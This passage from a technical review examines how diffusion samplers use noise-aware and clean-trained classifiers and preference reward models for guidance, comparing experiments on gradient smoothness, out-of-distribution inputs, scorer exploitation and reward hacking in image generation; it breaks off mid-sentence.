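Suppose the noisy image x_t could have come from only two clean images, one of a horse and one of a teapot, and both are equally likely. A classifier trained on clean images assigns "horse" a probability of 0.99 for the first and 0.01 for the second. The correct probability of "horse" given x_t is the average of the two, 0.5.

The denoised estimate x̂0 is the average of the pictures, a double exposure of horse and teapot. No photograph in the classifier's training data looks like that, so the classifier might return 0.9 or 0.02. Applying it directly to x_t is worse, because it then rates a noisy double exposure as if it were a finished photograph, and its training included no correct answer for such an input. A noise-aware network that has learned the average loss gives a definite but wrong answer, exp(−average loss) = √(0.99 × 0.01), or about 0.10.

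These errors affect the sampler through the gradient. Let w be the probability that x_t came from the horse photograph. The exact log probability is log(0.01 + 0.98w), and its slope with respect to w is 49.5 at w = 0.01, about 2 at w = 0.5 and 1 at w = 0.99. The exact term therefore pushes strongly while x_t looks like a teapot and weakly once it looks like a horse. For the network that has learned the average loss, the slope is 4.6 at every w, which is too small at the start and more than four times too large at the end.

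When the classifier scores x̂0, the size of the push depends on how its output changes as the double exposure becomes slightly more horse and less teapot. If the output falls, the sampler moves towards the teapot.

When many clean images are compatible with x_t, the chain rule turns the x̂0 method into

√ᾱ_t / (1 − ᾱ_t) · Cov[x_0 | x_t] · ∇ log p(y | x̂0)

where the last gradient is with respect to x̂0. Shen and colleagues use essentially this formula in a proof. The covariance matrix keeps only those directions in which the compatible images differ from one another, which should filter out some meaningless pixel patterns. But the classifier's slope still comes from a single point, the blend.

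Averaging the images before rating them introduces an error called the Jensen gap. *Decoupled Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems on Function Spaces* (2026) notes that this shortcut is exact only if the probability being scored is an affine function of the clean image, meaning it changes at a constant rate along any given direction. No useful image classifier is affine across images as different as a horse and a teapot. Late in sampling, the compatible images are nearly identical, and a reasonably smooth classifier is close to affine over such a small range, so the gap mostly disappears. *Guidance with Spherical Gaussian Constraint for Conditional Diffusion* (2024) proves a lower bound on the gap and gives it as one of two reasons guided samples leave the region of natural images.

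### How noise smooths a scorer

Even a scorer that estimates the right quantity can have a misleading gradient if its output changes sharply between similar images. Shen and colleagues argue that training on noisy images reduces this problem. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant L, where moving the input by a distance d changes the output by at most L · d. A small L therefore limits how much an adversarial example can change the output through a small change to the input.

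Their Proposition 3.2 starts with a loss ℓ that never exceeds C in size but may otherwise be as jagged as one likes. Averaging it over Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ gives a new loss,

ℓ̂(x) = E[ ℓ(x + σε) ]

which is C · √(2/(πσ²))-Lipschitz. The proof moves the derivative from the loss to the bell curve. The slope of ℓ̂ in any direction is then the average of ℓ(x + σε) · z/σ, where z is the component of ε in that direction, a standard normal variable. Because |ℓ| is at most C, the slope is at most C/σ times the average of |z|, which is √(2/π), or about 0.8.

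With C = 1, the limit is about 1.6 at σ = 0.5 and about 16 at σ = 0.05. It grows without bound as σ approaches zero, so the protection fades near the end of sampling, when the image is nearly clean. By then a noise-aware classifier does almost the same job as an ordinary one, and the proposition gives little reason to expect a better gradient from it.

The proposition also assumes a bounded loss, but cross-entropy, −log p, grows without limit as p approaches zero. The proposition can be applied to the probability p instead, which never exceeds 1, but guidance uses the gradient of log p, which is the gradient of p divided by p. At σ = 0.5 and p = 0.01, the bound allows log p to have a slope as large as 160.

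The proposition and the exact guidance term also use different averages. The proposition's average is over the ratings of noisy copies of an image, while the exact term's is over the clean images that might lie behind a noisy one. The exact term's average can be steeper. If the horse and teapot images were only two units apart and σ were 0.5, the probability of the horse would change at a rate of up to 1.73, slightly above the proposition's limit of 1.6.

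Most importantly, the proposition concerns an exactly smoothed loss. A trained network only approximates that loss, and its slope can be far off even where its output is close. A ripple 0.01 high that repeats every 0.001 units would barely affect a classifier's accuracy, but its slope would reach about 63. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (Kawar, Ganz and Elad, 2022) makes this objection to ordinary noise-aware classifiers, citing a proof that a classifier's gradients can change arbitrarily without affecting its cross-entropy loss or accuracy.

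They then tested whether better gradients help when both classifiers are noise-aware. They took Dhariwal and Nichol's classifier for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and trained a second one with the same architecture. For each training image, they added the usual noise and then altered the result by a distance of up to 0.5 to make the classifier err, stopping once it did. Guidance with the second classifier improved FID from 2.97 to 2.85 and precision from 0.78 to 0.82, but lowered recall from 0.59 to 0.56. People also compared 200 pairs of images. Of their 5,018 answers, 40.4% favoured the second classifier and 32.4% the first.

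The best guidance weight was 0.5 for the first classifier and 1 for the second. Guidance weights are not directly comparable across classifiers, so the higher value does not establish a later peak. The experiment also did not vary smoothness alone, since the attacked images were new training inputs. It still shows that two classifiers with the same exposure to Gaussian noise can guide differently.

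### Comparisons that would separate the causes

| Scorer and how the sampler uses it | Inputs resemble training data | Ideal version gives the exact term | Noise smooths the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise-aware, trained on labels, on x_t | yes, apart from drift | yes, at s = 1 | approximately |
| Noise-aware, trained to predict the loss, on x_t | yes, apart from drift | no | approximately |
| Clean-trained, on x_t | no | no | no |
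| Clean-trained, on x̂0 | mainly late in sampling | no | no |
| Clean-trained, averaged over many finished pictures | yes, apart from drift | yes, at s = 1 | through the averaging |

The usual comparison is between the first row and one of the two clean-trained methods below it, which differ from the first row in every column. Comparing the two noise-aware scorers would mostly isolate the effect of the quantity estimated. The last two rows use the same scorer, so any difference between them would come from how the sampler used it.

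The effect of the input distribution is harder to isolate, because training a classifier on labelled examples of its actual inputs also teaches it the right average. Even the remedy of Sastry and colleagues, who trained classifiers on denoised estimates, does both. A classifier trained on labelled double exposures learns how often each kind came from a horse, so its output for the earlier example could be 0.5.

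Smoothness and the averaging error are also related. According to the lower-bound paper on the Jensen gap, an earlier *upper* bound holds only if the loss has bounded derivatives. A smoother scorer trained on clean data could therefore have a smaller averaging error when rating x̂0, even if blends remained just as unfamiliar to it.

### Noised photographs and guided states

Optimization drift can still move a noise-aware scorer's inputs away from the noised photographs it was trained on. This would not happen with a perfect diffusion model, a perfect classifier and a guidance weight of 1, because the sampler's states would then match noised photographs of the requested class.

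Above a weight of 1, this match no longer holds, even for a perfect classifier. Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues (2024), in *What does guidance do?*, explain that raising a class probability to a power before adding noise gives a different result from raising it afterward. To sample clean images in proportion to p(x_0) · p(y | x_0)^s, the sampler would need the gradient of log E[p(y | x_0)^s | x_t], but it uses s times the gradient of log E[p(y | x_0) | x_t]. If the clean classifier is certain about both the horse and the teapot, its probabilities are 1 and 0, and raising them to a power changes nothing. The correct gradient is then the same for every s, but the sampler still multiplies it by s.

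The researchers demonstrated the effect with two classes of points that filled separate squares. Higher weights crowded the samples towards the edge farthest from the other class, even though every point in the requested square was equally good. At high weights, the states moved outside the square, into regions that noising real data would rarely reach, before coming back. The researchers estimated the gradients from the known distribution of points, so they didn't use a trained classifier.

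Small gradient errors can do serious harm during this excursion. Chidambaram and colleagues constructed cases in which the estimated gradients are accurate on average over noised data, to any chosen precision, but wrong in the regions the states pass through. With a large enough guidance weight, the samples almost always end up outside the data's range. The diffusion model is also off-distribution in the regions the states pass through, so it may cause the poor images at a high weight, rather than the scorer.

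Guidance without a scorer has the same problem. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* combines the predictions of a diffusion model that receives the class or caption with those of one that doesn't, and amplifies the difference by a chosen weight. *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (2022) reports that high weights push x̂0 outside the range of −1 to 1 that all training pixels occupy. The diffusion model then receives states derived from its own out-of-range predictions, and the images become oversaturated or sampling diverges. Limiting the pixel values at each step made very high weights usable.

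Chidambaram and colleagues found a milder version in a small ImageNet test with Dhariwal and Nichol's noise-aware classifier. Of the guidance weights they tried, 5 was the largest that kept final pixel values within the valid range, and they thought its images looked best. Larger weights introduced visual oddities, but the swing out and back did not appear even at 25.

Park, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Alignment Guidance*, measured the departure from noised data more directly. They trained a network to predict the step t from a properly noised sample, then recorded how far its predictions were from the true step during guided sampling. They also used the network's gradient to move states back towards the expected noise level. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images, raising the strength of x̂0 guidance from 1 to 5 worsened FID from 217 to 385 and cut the share of samples classified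 as the requested class from 57.5% to 29.4%. With the correction and the same guiding classifier, the share at strength 5 was 41.0%, so some of the damage came from guidance moving states away from the expected noise level. The correction fixes only part of the mismatch, since a state can have the expected amount of noise and still contain a picture unlike any photograph.

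## Experiments comparing scorers in guided image generation

Researchers have compared noise-aware classifiers with classifiers trained on clean images by testing both on noised photographs, and by guiding a diffusion model with each and comparing the generated images. Most of these experiments date from 2021 to 2024. In 2025, Vaeth and colleagues added an experiment that varied the guidance weight for both kinds of classifier, which is necessary to test whether one is exploited sooner than the other.

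### Classifiers tested on their own

Vaeth and colleagues trained two copies of a small network to detect the attribute "female" in 64-by-64-pixel images from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. They trained one copy only on clean photographs and the other on photographs that had each been put through a random number of the diffusion model's 400 noising steps.

The clean-trained copy's accuracy fell to chance before step 100. At step 100, the researchers' noise schedule still gives the photograph a weight of about 0.88, against 0.48 for the noise. Sampling runs from step 400 down to step 0, so a sampler that fed x_t to this classifier would get almost no useful information for the first three quarters of the run.

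The researchers also measured how steady each classifier was. They added the same noise pattern to a photograph at two neighbouring noise levels, then divided the change in the classifier's output, and the change in its gradient, by the change in the image. The clean-trained classifier was much less steady on both measures. When it rated x̂0 instead of x_t, its accuracy was high again and its gradient became much steadier, though still less steady than the noise-aware classifier's. Accuracy may have recovered partly because the task was easy, since a face can still look female at a level of blur that would hide a bird's species.

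An exponential moving average removed most of the remaining difference in steadiness, especially in the less noisy half of the range, although a steady direction can still be wrong. At each step, the average keeps 99% of the previous direction and adds 1% of the new gradient.

*GradCheck*, an earlier study from the same group, measured how steady the classifiers' gradients were during guided sampling. The classifiers guided a diffusion model, trained on synthetic pictures of four kinds of ball, to generate baseballs. The noise-aware classifier's gradient pushed the image in similar directions from one step to the next. The clean-trained classifier's gradient on x_t pushed it in almost perpendicular directions, as random vectors in a high-dimensional space would, so most of its guidance cancelled out. A thousand one-unit pushes move an image 1,000 units if they all point the same way, but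 only about 32 units, the square root of 1,000, if their directions are unrelated.

Shen and colleagues compared two classifiers without using a diffusion model. They started from an image with a random background and took 1,000 gradient steps to raise a classifier's score for "cock" or "goldfinch". The result resembled the bird when they used a noise-aware classifier, but was unrecognizable when they used ResNet-50, a standard network trained on clean photographs.

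They then averaged ResNet-50's gradient over ten random alterations of the image, such as shifts, colour changes and cut-out patches. The bird's colour and shape began to appear, although the network and its training data had not changed. At least part of the original failure therefore came from the jagged gradient, the problem their smoothing theorem addresses. The researchers judged pictures of two classes by eye, so the results illustrate the problem but don't measure it.

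### Failed steering and exploitation in guided samples

*GradCheck* guided the ball model with both classifiers, on both kinds of input, with and without Adam, an adaptive averaging method from neural network training. Accuracy is the share of finished images that the guiding classifier labelled as baseballs. FID compares the finished images with real baseball pictures from the training set.

| Classifier and input | FID | Accuracy | FID with Adam | Accuracy with Adam |
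|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise-aware, on x_t | 26.6 | 96.9% | 26.6 | 92.2% |
| Noise-aware, on x̂0 | 38.1 | 81.3% | 34.5 | 78.1% |
| Clean-trained, on x_t | 126.5 | 15.6% | 127.5 | 15.6% |
| Clean-trained, on x̂0 | 103.3 | 39.1% | 24.3 | 85.9% |

The clean-trained classifier did very badly on x_t, but the optimizer did not exploit it. Exploitation requires the score to rise, and the classifier itself labeled only 10 of the 64 finished images as baseballs, fewer than the 16 or so expected from choosing one of the four balls at random. This is failed steering, the first alternative to exploitation described at the start.

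The two noise-aware rows come closer to isolating the effect of unfamiliar inputs, because both use the same classifier. When the sampler gave it x̂0, a type of blurred image missing from its training data, FID worsened from 26.6 to 38.1 and accuracy fell from 62 of 64 images to 52. This fits the idea that unfamiliar inputs worsen guidance. But switching to x̂0 also introduces the averaging error described earlier and sends the gradient back through the diffusion model. *GradCheck* suggests another cause, that extra stabilization over-regularizes gradients that were already good.

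The last row shows that a classifier can guide well without training on noise. With x̂0 and Adam together, the clean-trained classifier reached the lowest FID in the table, although its accuracy was lower than that of the noise-aware classifier on x_t. Adam made no difference on x_t, so averaging helped only once the gradient contained some information about the class. The researchers generated only 64 images per setting, too few for a precise FID, and chose the guidance weight to suit the noise-aware classifier on x_t.

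Vaeth and colleagues ran a larger version, with 50,176 images for each setting. Guiding with the clean-trained classifier on x_t failed completely on CelebA and on the ball pictures, which now had three kinds of ball. On CelebA, the guidance pushed the sampler so far off course that it produced no samples.

The same classifier worked when guidance used x̂0 and the moving average. This guidance raised the share of balls that the guiding classifier labelled as baseballs from 29.6% to 91.1% and lowered the FID against real baseballs from 155.2 to 18.5.

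The researchers also tried this method on an existing diffusion model of 256-by-256 faces. The guiding classifier labelled more than 99% of the guided images as female, and the FID against real photographs of women improved by 7.5 points. In hand-picked cases where the unguided model had produced a man, however, guidance changed the face only slightly, towards features the classifier treats as female. A near-perfect score for such a slight change could be mild exploitation. The study did not use an independent classifier or human raters, either of which could have settled the question.

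Shen and colleagues' failed attempt to generate an indigo bird is a clearer case. They guided an ImageNet diffusion model with the clean-trained ResNet-50 on x̂0 and recorded its loss at every step, along with its loss on 100 real photographs of indigo birds for comparison. The loss fluctuated during the early, noisy steps and then dropped quickly to a low level, even in a run that didn't produce the bird. They attribute the failure to adversarial gradients, which lower the loss without moving the image towards the target.

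This run meets the definition of exploitation because the classifier's score was good but the picture was wrong. It shows that an optimizer can exploit a clean-trained classifier, but not that it does so at a lower guidance weight than with a noise-aware one, because it is a single example and Shen and colleagues did not show the equivalent curve for a noise-aware classifier.

Their remedy was to add the random alterations and an adaptive step size to FreeDoM, an existing method that applies networks trained on clean images to x̂0. They did not change the scorer's training data. When the target was a sketch of a face, the mismatch with the sketch fell from 34.2 to 30.4 and FID fell from 52.2 to 41.3.

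The experiments with text prompts used CLIP, a network that rates how well an image matches a caption, to guide generation, and a larger version of CLIP to judge the results. Using a different version as the judge was meant to reduce the risk of rewarding images that had merely fooled the first. The larger version's score rose from 25.9 to 27.7. Better use of the same scorer can therefore improve scores on a measure that is not being optimized, although the experiment does not separate the effects of the alterations and the step size.

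### A clean-trained classifier with a better FID

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2023) report the result most at odds with the claim that learned scorers are exploited sooner on inputs unlike their training data, in *Elucidating the Design Space of Classifier-Guided Diffusion Generation*. They guided Dhariwal and Nichol's diffusion model for ImageNet at 128 by 128 pixels with either Dhariwal and Nichol's noise-aware classifier or a publicly available ResNet trained on clean photographs. Each run produced 10,000 images in 250 steps.

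| Scorer and arrangement | FID |
|---|---|
| Noise-aware classifier, on x_t | 8.27 |
| Clean-trained ResNet, on x_t | 8.61 |
| Clean-trained ResNet, on x̂0 | 7.17 |
| Clean-trained ResNet, then the noise-aware classifier for the last 50 steps | 6.94 |
| Clean-trained ResNet, on x̂0, with smoother activations | 6.61 |
| Clean-trained ResNet, on x̂0, with all adjustments | 5.19 |

The ResNet on x_t and the noise-aware classifier differed by only 0.34, whereas the ResNet should have done much worse if unfamiliar inputs were the main obstacle. The ResNet did better by 1.10 on x̂0, even though x̂0 is still unlike a normal photograph at the noisy steps.

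The remaining gains came from changing how the sampler used the ResNet. One change, which needed no retraining, replaced the ReLU activation function, which has a sharp corner at zero, with a rounded version called softplus. FID fell steadily from 7.17 to 6.61 as the corner became rounder. This result supports the view that smoothness matters separately from the training distribution.

Another change altered the direction of the push. If f_i is the classifier's raw output for class i, the log probability of the requested class y is

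log p(y | x) = f_y − log Σ exp(f_i)

When the classifier is nearly certain of y, the gradients of the two terms almost cancel and the guidance becomes weak. Ma and colleagues multiplied the outputs inside the sum by 0.5, so that about half of the gradient of f_y remains even then. In a separate comparison, this change lowered FID from 6.20 to 5.27.

However, the exact guidance term is supposed to fade when the image already belongs to the class. This improvement came from departing from exact guidance, so it does not show that the ResNet had become a more accurate classifier. The last adjustment strengthened guidance in the middle of the run.

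Ma and colleagues attribute the ResNet's success to its calibration, meaning how well a classifier's confidence matches its success rate. For example, a well-calibrated classifier correctly labels about 80% of the images on which it is 80% confident. They measured calibration on the sampler's intermediate images. The ResNet was better calibrated until the last 50 steps, when the images were nearly clean and the noise-aware classifier was better calibrated. They concluded that training on very noisy images had not helped the noise-aware classifier to guide. Switching from the ResNet to the noise-aware classifier for the last 50 steps gave a better FID than using either alone.

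This is the reverse of what the simple claim predicts, since noise-aware training should help most where the noise is strongest. But calibration is a weak test of how well a classifier guides. A classifier that gave each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes a probability of 0.001 for every image would be perfectly calibrated on a balanced set of images, but its gradient would be zero. Ma and colleagues prove that a smooth estimate has an accurate gradient if it approaches the true probability across the whole space of inputs, but a small calibration error does not guarantee that the estimate does so.

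Their measurements show signs of the problem. With steps counted back from the finished image, the ResNet's calibration error on x_t rose from 0.25 at step 0 to 0.46 at step 40, then fell to 0.31 at step 80, although the images there were noisier still. The extra noise cannot have made the images more familiar to the ResNet. More likely, its confidence fell towards its poor accuracy.

The FID figures also do not reliably rank the scorers by how easily each is exploited. The diffusion model already received the class label, so it would have generated mostly the right kind of object even with a useless classifier. In *GradCheck* and in Vaeth and colleagues' experiments, the diffusion model received no label and the classifier had to supply all the class information. This may explain why a classifier trained on clean images failed completely there when applied to x_t but did so little harm here.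 Ma and colleagues report an unguided FID of 5.91 for 50,000 images but none for 10,000. FID tends to be higher for smaller sets, so it is unclear whether the ResNet on x_t was any better than no guidance.

Besides their exposure to noise, the two classifiers differed in architecture and training procedure. The noise-aware one uses half of a U-Net, the type of network common in diffusion models, while the other is a ResNet, which might simply be a better classifier. Ma and colleagues also do not report applying the smoother activations, altered direction or new schedule to the noise-aware classifier, and these changes might have helped it too.

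The paper also does not state the guidance weights for these runs, and a single weight can favour one classifier over the other. The clean-trained classifier still did better when both sides were tuned. With 50,000 images, the best ResNet-50 arrangement reached an FID of 2.36, against 2.97 for the noise-aware classifier at the weight Dhariwal and Nichol had found best for it. However, only the clean-trained classifier had the other adjustments.

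FID is weak evidence about exploitation. When Ma and colleagues added ResNet guidance to DiT, a newer diffusion model, FID improved from 2.27 to 2.12, but precision fell from 0.828 to 0.817. Recall rose from 0.57 to 0.59, so the better FID seems to have come from greater variety rather than more realistic images. The ResNet results are good evidence that a classifier doesn't need training on noise to achieve a good FID, but they don't show which classifier an optimizer would exploit first.

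### Weaknesses that noise-aware training leaves in place

For *GLIDE*, an OpenAI text-to-image system, Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues (2021) trained a version of CLIP on noisy images and gave it the noise level as an input. They report that it guided image generation better than the public CLIP, which was trained on clean images, and did so without the image alterations and extra losses that others had needed to make the public version work. They suggest that the public version did worse because the noisy intermediate images are out-of-distribution for it.

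They offered this as a hypothesis. Their CLIP also differed from the public one in other ways, since they trained it themselves to work at 64 by 64 pixels and to take the noise level into account. Training on noise may also have smoothed its gradient. The comparison therefore has the same confounds as the one between noise-aware and clean-trained classifiers.

Even so, people preferred images made with classifier-free guidance, which uses no separate scorer, to images guided by the noise-aware CLIP, both for realism and for how well they matched the caption.

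Kawar and colleagues used a noise-aware classifier to push photographs towards a different class in seven large gradient steps, with the noise level set to zero. The changes contained more adversarial noise, and looked less like the requested class, than those produced by their adversarially trained version of the classifier. Training on noisy images smooths a classifier least at this noise level. Shen and colleagues saw the same ordering in their pictures of birds, where a classifier trained to resist adversarial examples gave the most vivid images, ahead of the noise-aware one. They argue that noise-aware classifiers also suffer from adversarial gradients, though less than classifiers trained on clean images.

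The gain in FID described earlier was small compared with the improvement from 5.91 to 2.97 that ordinary noise-aware guidance had already brought. Still, with survey answers of "same" excluded, a majority of human raters preferred the adversarially trained classifier's image in 61.5% of the pairs and the ordinary classifier's in 31.5%. When Kawar and colleagues counted only pairs with more than 80% agreement, the shares were 21.5% and 8.5%. Training on noise had left errors in the gradient large enough to visibly affect the images.

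### Metrics that guidance may also fool

The survey matters because the automatic measures of image quality also depend on learned models. FID and the Inception Score both rely on an image classifier called Inception. The Inception Score is higher when Inception classifies each image confidently and the whole set covers many classes. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (Ho and Salimans, 2022) raised the concern that classifier guidance might do well on these measures simply because it is adversarial against such classifiers. Adversarial examples made for one classifier often fool another, so a better FID could result from the same exploitation that researchers are trying to detect.

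Ho and Salimans answered with classifier-free guidance, in which no step follows the gradient of a classifier. It still produced the familiar trade-off. On ImageNet at 128 by 128 pixels, with 256 sampling steps:

| Classifier-free guidance weight | FID | Inception Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.27 | 82 |
| 0.3 | 2.43 | 158 |
| 1 | 7.86 | 298 |
| 4 | 21.53 | 421 |

A method can therefore score well on these measures without attacking a classifier. Classifier guidance may still be attacking its classifier, since two methods can reach the same FID for different reasons. FID also improved and then worsened when there was no scorer to exploit, which confirms that this pattern is weak evidence of exploitation.

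The Inception Score has the opposite problem, because it kept rising while FID got much worse. Anyone looking only at the Inception Score would conclude that more guidance was always better. The accuracy figures in *GradCheck* and in Vaeth and colleagues' study are even weaker evidence of quality, because they come from the same classifier that guided the images. They show whether the optimizer raised the score, but another measure is needed to show whether the images improved.

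### What happens as the guidance weight rises

Results at a single weight cannot show which scorer the optimizer exploits sooner. Dhariwal and Nichol report that they could increase the weight on noise-aware classifiers tenfold without obtaining adversarial examples, which is consistent with the rise in precision described earlier. This suggests that a well-trained noise-aware classifier can tolerate a wide range of weights, but does not show whether a clean-trained one would tolerate a narrower range.

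Kawar and colleagues ran sweeps with two noise-aware classifiers, one with adversarial training and one without. On ImageNet they measured precision and recall:

| Weight | Precision, ordinary | Precision, adversarially trained | Recall, ordinary | Recall, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
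| 2 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.37 | 0.39 |

Precision was still rising at the highest weight for both classifiers. FID began to worsen at a weight of 0.5 for one and 1 for the other, but the fall in recall is enough to explain that. By these measures, neither classifier shows clear exploitation at any weight tested.

On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images, both classifiers gave their best FID at a guidance weight of 0.125, with scores of 7.62 for the ordinary classifier and 7.58 for the adversarially trained one. The adversarially trained classifier had the better FID at every weight above zero. Its better gradients therefore improved the results slightly without changing which weight worked best, although the weights tested were far enough apart to hide a small shift.

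Ma and colleagues also varied optimization pressure by repeating the guidance at each sampling step. One, two and three rounds with the clean-trained ResNet gave FIDs of 7.17, 7.06 and 7.14. The differences are small, and they did not run the same test with a noise-aware scorer.

Among these studies, only Vaeth and colleagues' sweeps included both a noise-aware and a clean-trained classifier. On CelebA, they measured FID between the guided images and real photographs of women. With the noise-aware classifier, FID improved until the guidance weight reached about 40 and then worsened. With the clean-trained classifier, used with x̂0 and the moving average, the best FID was 13.9, at a weight of 150, which was better than the noise-aware classifier achieved at any weight they tried.

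Quality peaked at a higher guidance weight with the clean-trained classifier, the opposite of what the claim predicts, but the two classifiers' weights are not directly comparable. A weight of 150 with a moving average does not necessarily push harder than a weight of 40 without one, because averaging shrinks a gradient that keeps changing direction. If successive gradients were completely unrelated, averaging would reduce their typical size to about 7% of the original, and a weight of 150 would push about as hard as an unaveraged weight of 11. If the gradient never changed, the average would start at zero and reach 63% of full strength after 100 of the 400 steps, so guidance would be weak mainly at the start.

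Replacing the moving average with Adam, which rescales the gradient, meant that the same clean-trained classifier needed a much lower weight. The position of the peak therefore depends on how the sampler processes the gradient as well as on the scorer. Class-specific FID, like ordinary FID, can also start to worsen because the generated women's faces become less varied.

KL divergence would give a fairer scale. At each step, guidance shifts the mean of a Gaussian by s · Σ · g, where g is the gradient after any averaging, and leaves the variance Σ unchanged. The KL divergence between the guided and unguided versions of that step is

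½ · s² · gᵀ Σ g

Adding this up over the run and averaging over guided samples gives the KL divergence between the two sampling processes. The KL divergence between their finished images is at most this large. The sum already accounts for a scorer with large gradients, or for averaging that shrinks them. Vaeth and colleagues plotted their results against the raw weight, so we don't know which of the two peaks comes first on this scale.

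*GradCheck* put the two classifiers on a more comparable scale by dividing each gradient by its length before applying the weight. But it compared them at only one weight, 0.04, which the researchers had chosen because it suited the noise-aware classifier.

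## Preference scorers for unfinished images and unfinished text

Reward models fitted to human preferences have the same problem as the image classifiers in the last section when an optimizer needs a score partway through generation. People compare finished images and answers, but a method that steers generation has only a noisy image or a partial answer to score.

A scorer could estimate how good an unfinished output will probably be when finished, or how good it looks so far. These estimates can differ because an answer can open fluently and still end in a mistake. Steering depends on predicted final quality, which the exact guidance term also requires. A scorer that is accurate in either sense may still be exploitable when outputs are optimized against it.

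### Training a reward model on noised images

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, built the reward model DiNa-LRM on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a text-to-image diffusion model. They trained it on about 0.8 million human comparisons from the HPDv3 dataset. For each pair, they picked a noise level t between 0 and 1, mixed the same noise into both images with weight t on the noise and 1 − t on the image, and kept the human's label.

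They then varied the noise levels used in training. The table gives the percentage of test pairs in which the model ranked the human-preferred image higher.

| Noise in training | HPDv3 | HPDv2 | ImageReward | GenAI-Bench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (t = 0) | 74.4 | 59.2 | 58.6 | 67.6 | 64.9 |
| t = 0.2 only | 74.7 | 62.9 | 59.6 | 68.0 | 66.3 |
| t = 0.7 only | 73.3 | 73.8 | 59.9 | 68.0 | 68.8 |
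| All levels | 75.1 | 78.7 | 60.9 | 68.0 | 70.7 |
| All levels, uncertainty tied to noise | 75.0 | 82.1 | 60.3 | 68.4 | 71.5 |

On HPDv3, which comes from the same source as the training data, noise made almost no difference. Most of the gain came from one test set outside that source, HPDv2, which rose by 19.5 points between the first row and the fourth and accounts for about 85% of the rise in the average. GenAI-Bench, also from outside it, rose by only 0.5 points.

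The test images were all finished pictures, so training on noisy images had improved the model's scoring of finished ones. Noise seems to have worked as data augmentation, giving the model many versions of each pair under one label. Noise hides fine detail first, so a model trained on noisy pairs can't rely on textures that happen to separate preferred images from rejected ones in one dataset. It has to use content and composition, which probably carry over better to other images.

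Noise-aware training can therefore help a scorer through this augmentation effect as well as by making noisy inputs familiar. But two features of the experiment make the effect harder to interpret. First, the underlying diffusion model had learned its features from noisy images, so clean images may suit it poorly. Accuracy was highest when the researchers added noise at a level between 0.3 and 0.7 to the finished images before scoring them. Second, their default test level was 0.4, and they give no other level for this comparison. If they used 0.4 throughout, the model trained at t = 0 was scoring noise it had never seen. That mismatch can't explain everything, since the same model stayed within a point of the best on HPDv3.

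The last row of the table changes how much a lead in score counts. The model's probability that the preferred image wins is

Φ( (r⁺ − r⁻) / √(2 · (2t² + 0.01)) )

where r⁺ and r⁻ are the scores of the preferred and rejected images, and Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. A lead of 0.2 means a 92% chance of winning at t = 0 but only 56% at t = 0.7. Training therefore treats a very noisy pair as weak evidence about what people like.

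### Scoring very noisy images

An earlier method, Step-by-step Preference Optimization (SPO), rated each intermediate state by estimating its denoised version, decoding that estimate to pixels and scoring it with a CLIP-based reward model. At high noise the estimates were too blurred for the reward model, so SPO skipped roughly the noisiest quarter of the 1,000 steps.

*Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization* (2025) replaced that scorer with the Latent Reward Model (LRM), which reuses the diffusion model's own network and reads x_t directly. At each step, the sampler draws four candidates for the next state from the same starting point. The generator learns to favour the candidate LRM scores highest over the one it scores lowest.

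The researchers tested this on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with different ranges of steps. Using all the steps raised the score on GenEval, a benchmark that checks whether an image contains the requested objects, colours and positions, from 42.6 to 48.4. Using only steps 750 to 950, nearly all of which SPO had skipped, raised it to 48.3. Using steps 0 to 700 raised it to 44.9, and using steps 0 to 200 lowered it to 40.1.

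So LRM was useful at the early steps, where SPO's designers had not trusted their scorer. But the LRM researchers suggest a reason that has little to do with the scorer. Early steps fix an image's layout and style, so a correct choice there matters more. Testing SPO's scorer on those steps would have shown how much its inaccuracy hurt the results, but they did not do this.

They also questioned keeping the human's label after adding noise. If the winner had better details but matched the prompt less well, noise could hide those details and make the loser look better. In LRM's source data, over 70% of winning images scored lower than the losing image on an automatic measure of beauty, of match with the prompt, or both. Filtering the data from 511,840 pairs to 168,539, mainly to remove such conflicts, raised the GenEval score from 45.7 to 48.4. The original label is unreliable only for judging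 the noisy images themselves. It still correctly records which finished image won, so it suits a scorer that predicts that outcome.

In *Latent Reward Registers for Diffusion Preference Alignment*, Feng, Guan and colleagues (2026) explicitly aimed to predict how finished images would rank. They added 32 trainable "register" tokens that read a frozen diffusion model's internal activations without changing them. They trained the tokens to reproduce the rankings that two existing reward models, HPSv3 and ImageReward, had given the finished images.

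At t = 0.8, where an image is one part picture to four parts noise, the registers matched the human label on 68.3% of 54,170 pairs, compared with 66.5% for DiNa-LRM and 58.0% for the better of two LRM versions. HPSv3 matched it on 74.8% of the same pairs when scoring the finished images. No optimizer had altered these images, so the figures don't measure drift.

### Optimizing against the new scorers

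Liu and colleagues also tested DiNa-LRM as a training signal. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for 150 steps to raise DiNa-LRM's score, using ReFL, a method that follows the reward's gradient back through the last denoising steps. As a check, they tracked PickScore, a reward model that was not used in training. The optimized score and PickScore rose together, and both rose faster than in a matching run that optimized HPSv3.

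Neither run reached a peak, so the experiment tested only their speed. It also left out the most informative comparison, the version of DiNa-LRM trained only on clean images.

Longer optimization did lead to reward hacking. Late in reinforcement learning, Liu and colleagues saw PickScore stall or fall while DiNa-LRM's own score levelled off or fluctuated. By step 780 the generator was adding people to scenes whose prompts mentioned none, and drifting towards an anime style. The researchers had noticed that the reward model scored images with people higher. Such images are presumably common in its training data, so this looks more like a bias learned from familiar inputs than a failure on unfamiliar ones. Penalizing the generator for straying from its original version delayed the reward hacking.

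Feng and colleagues used their registers to guide sampling directly, without retraining the generator. Their update avoids the scale problem that made guidance weights so hard to compare earlier:

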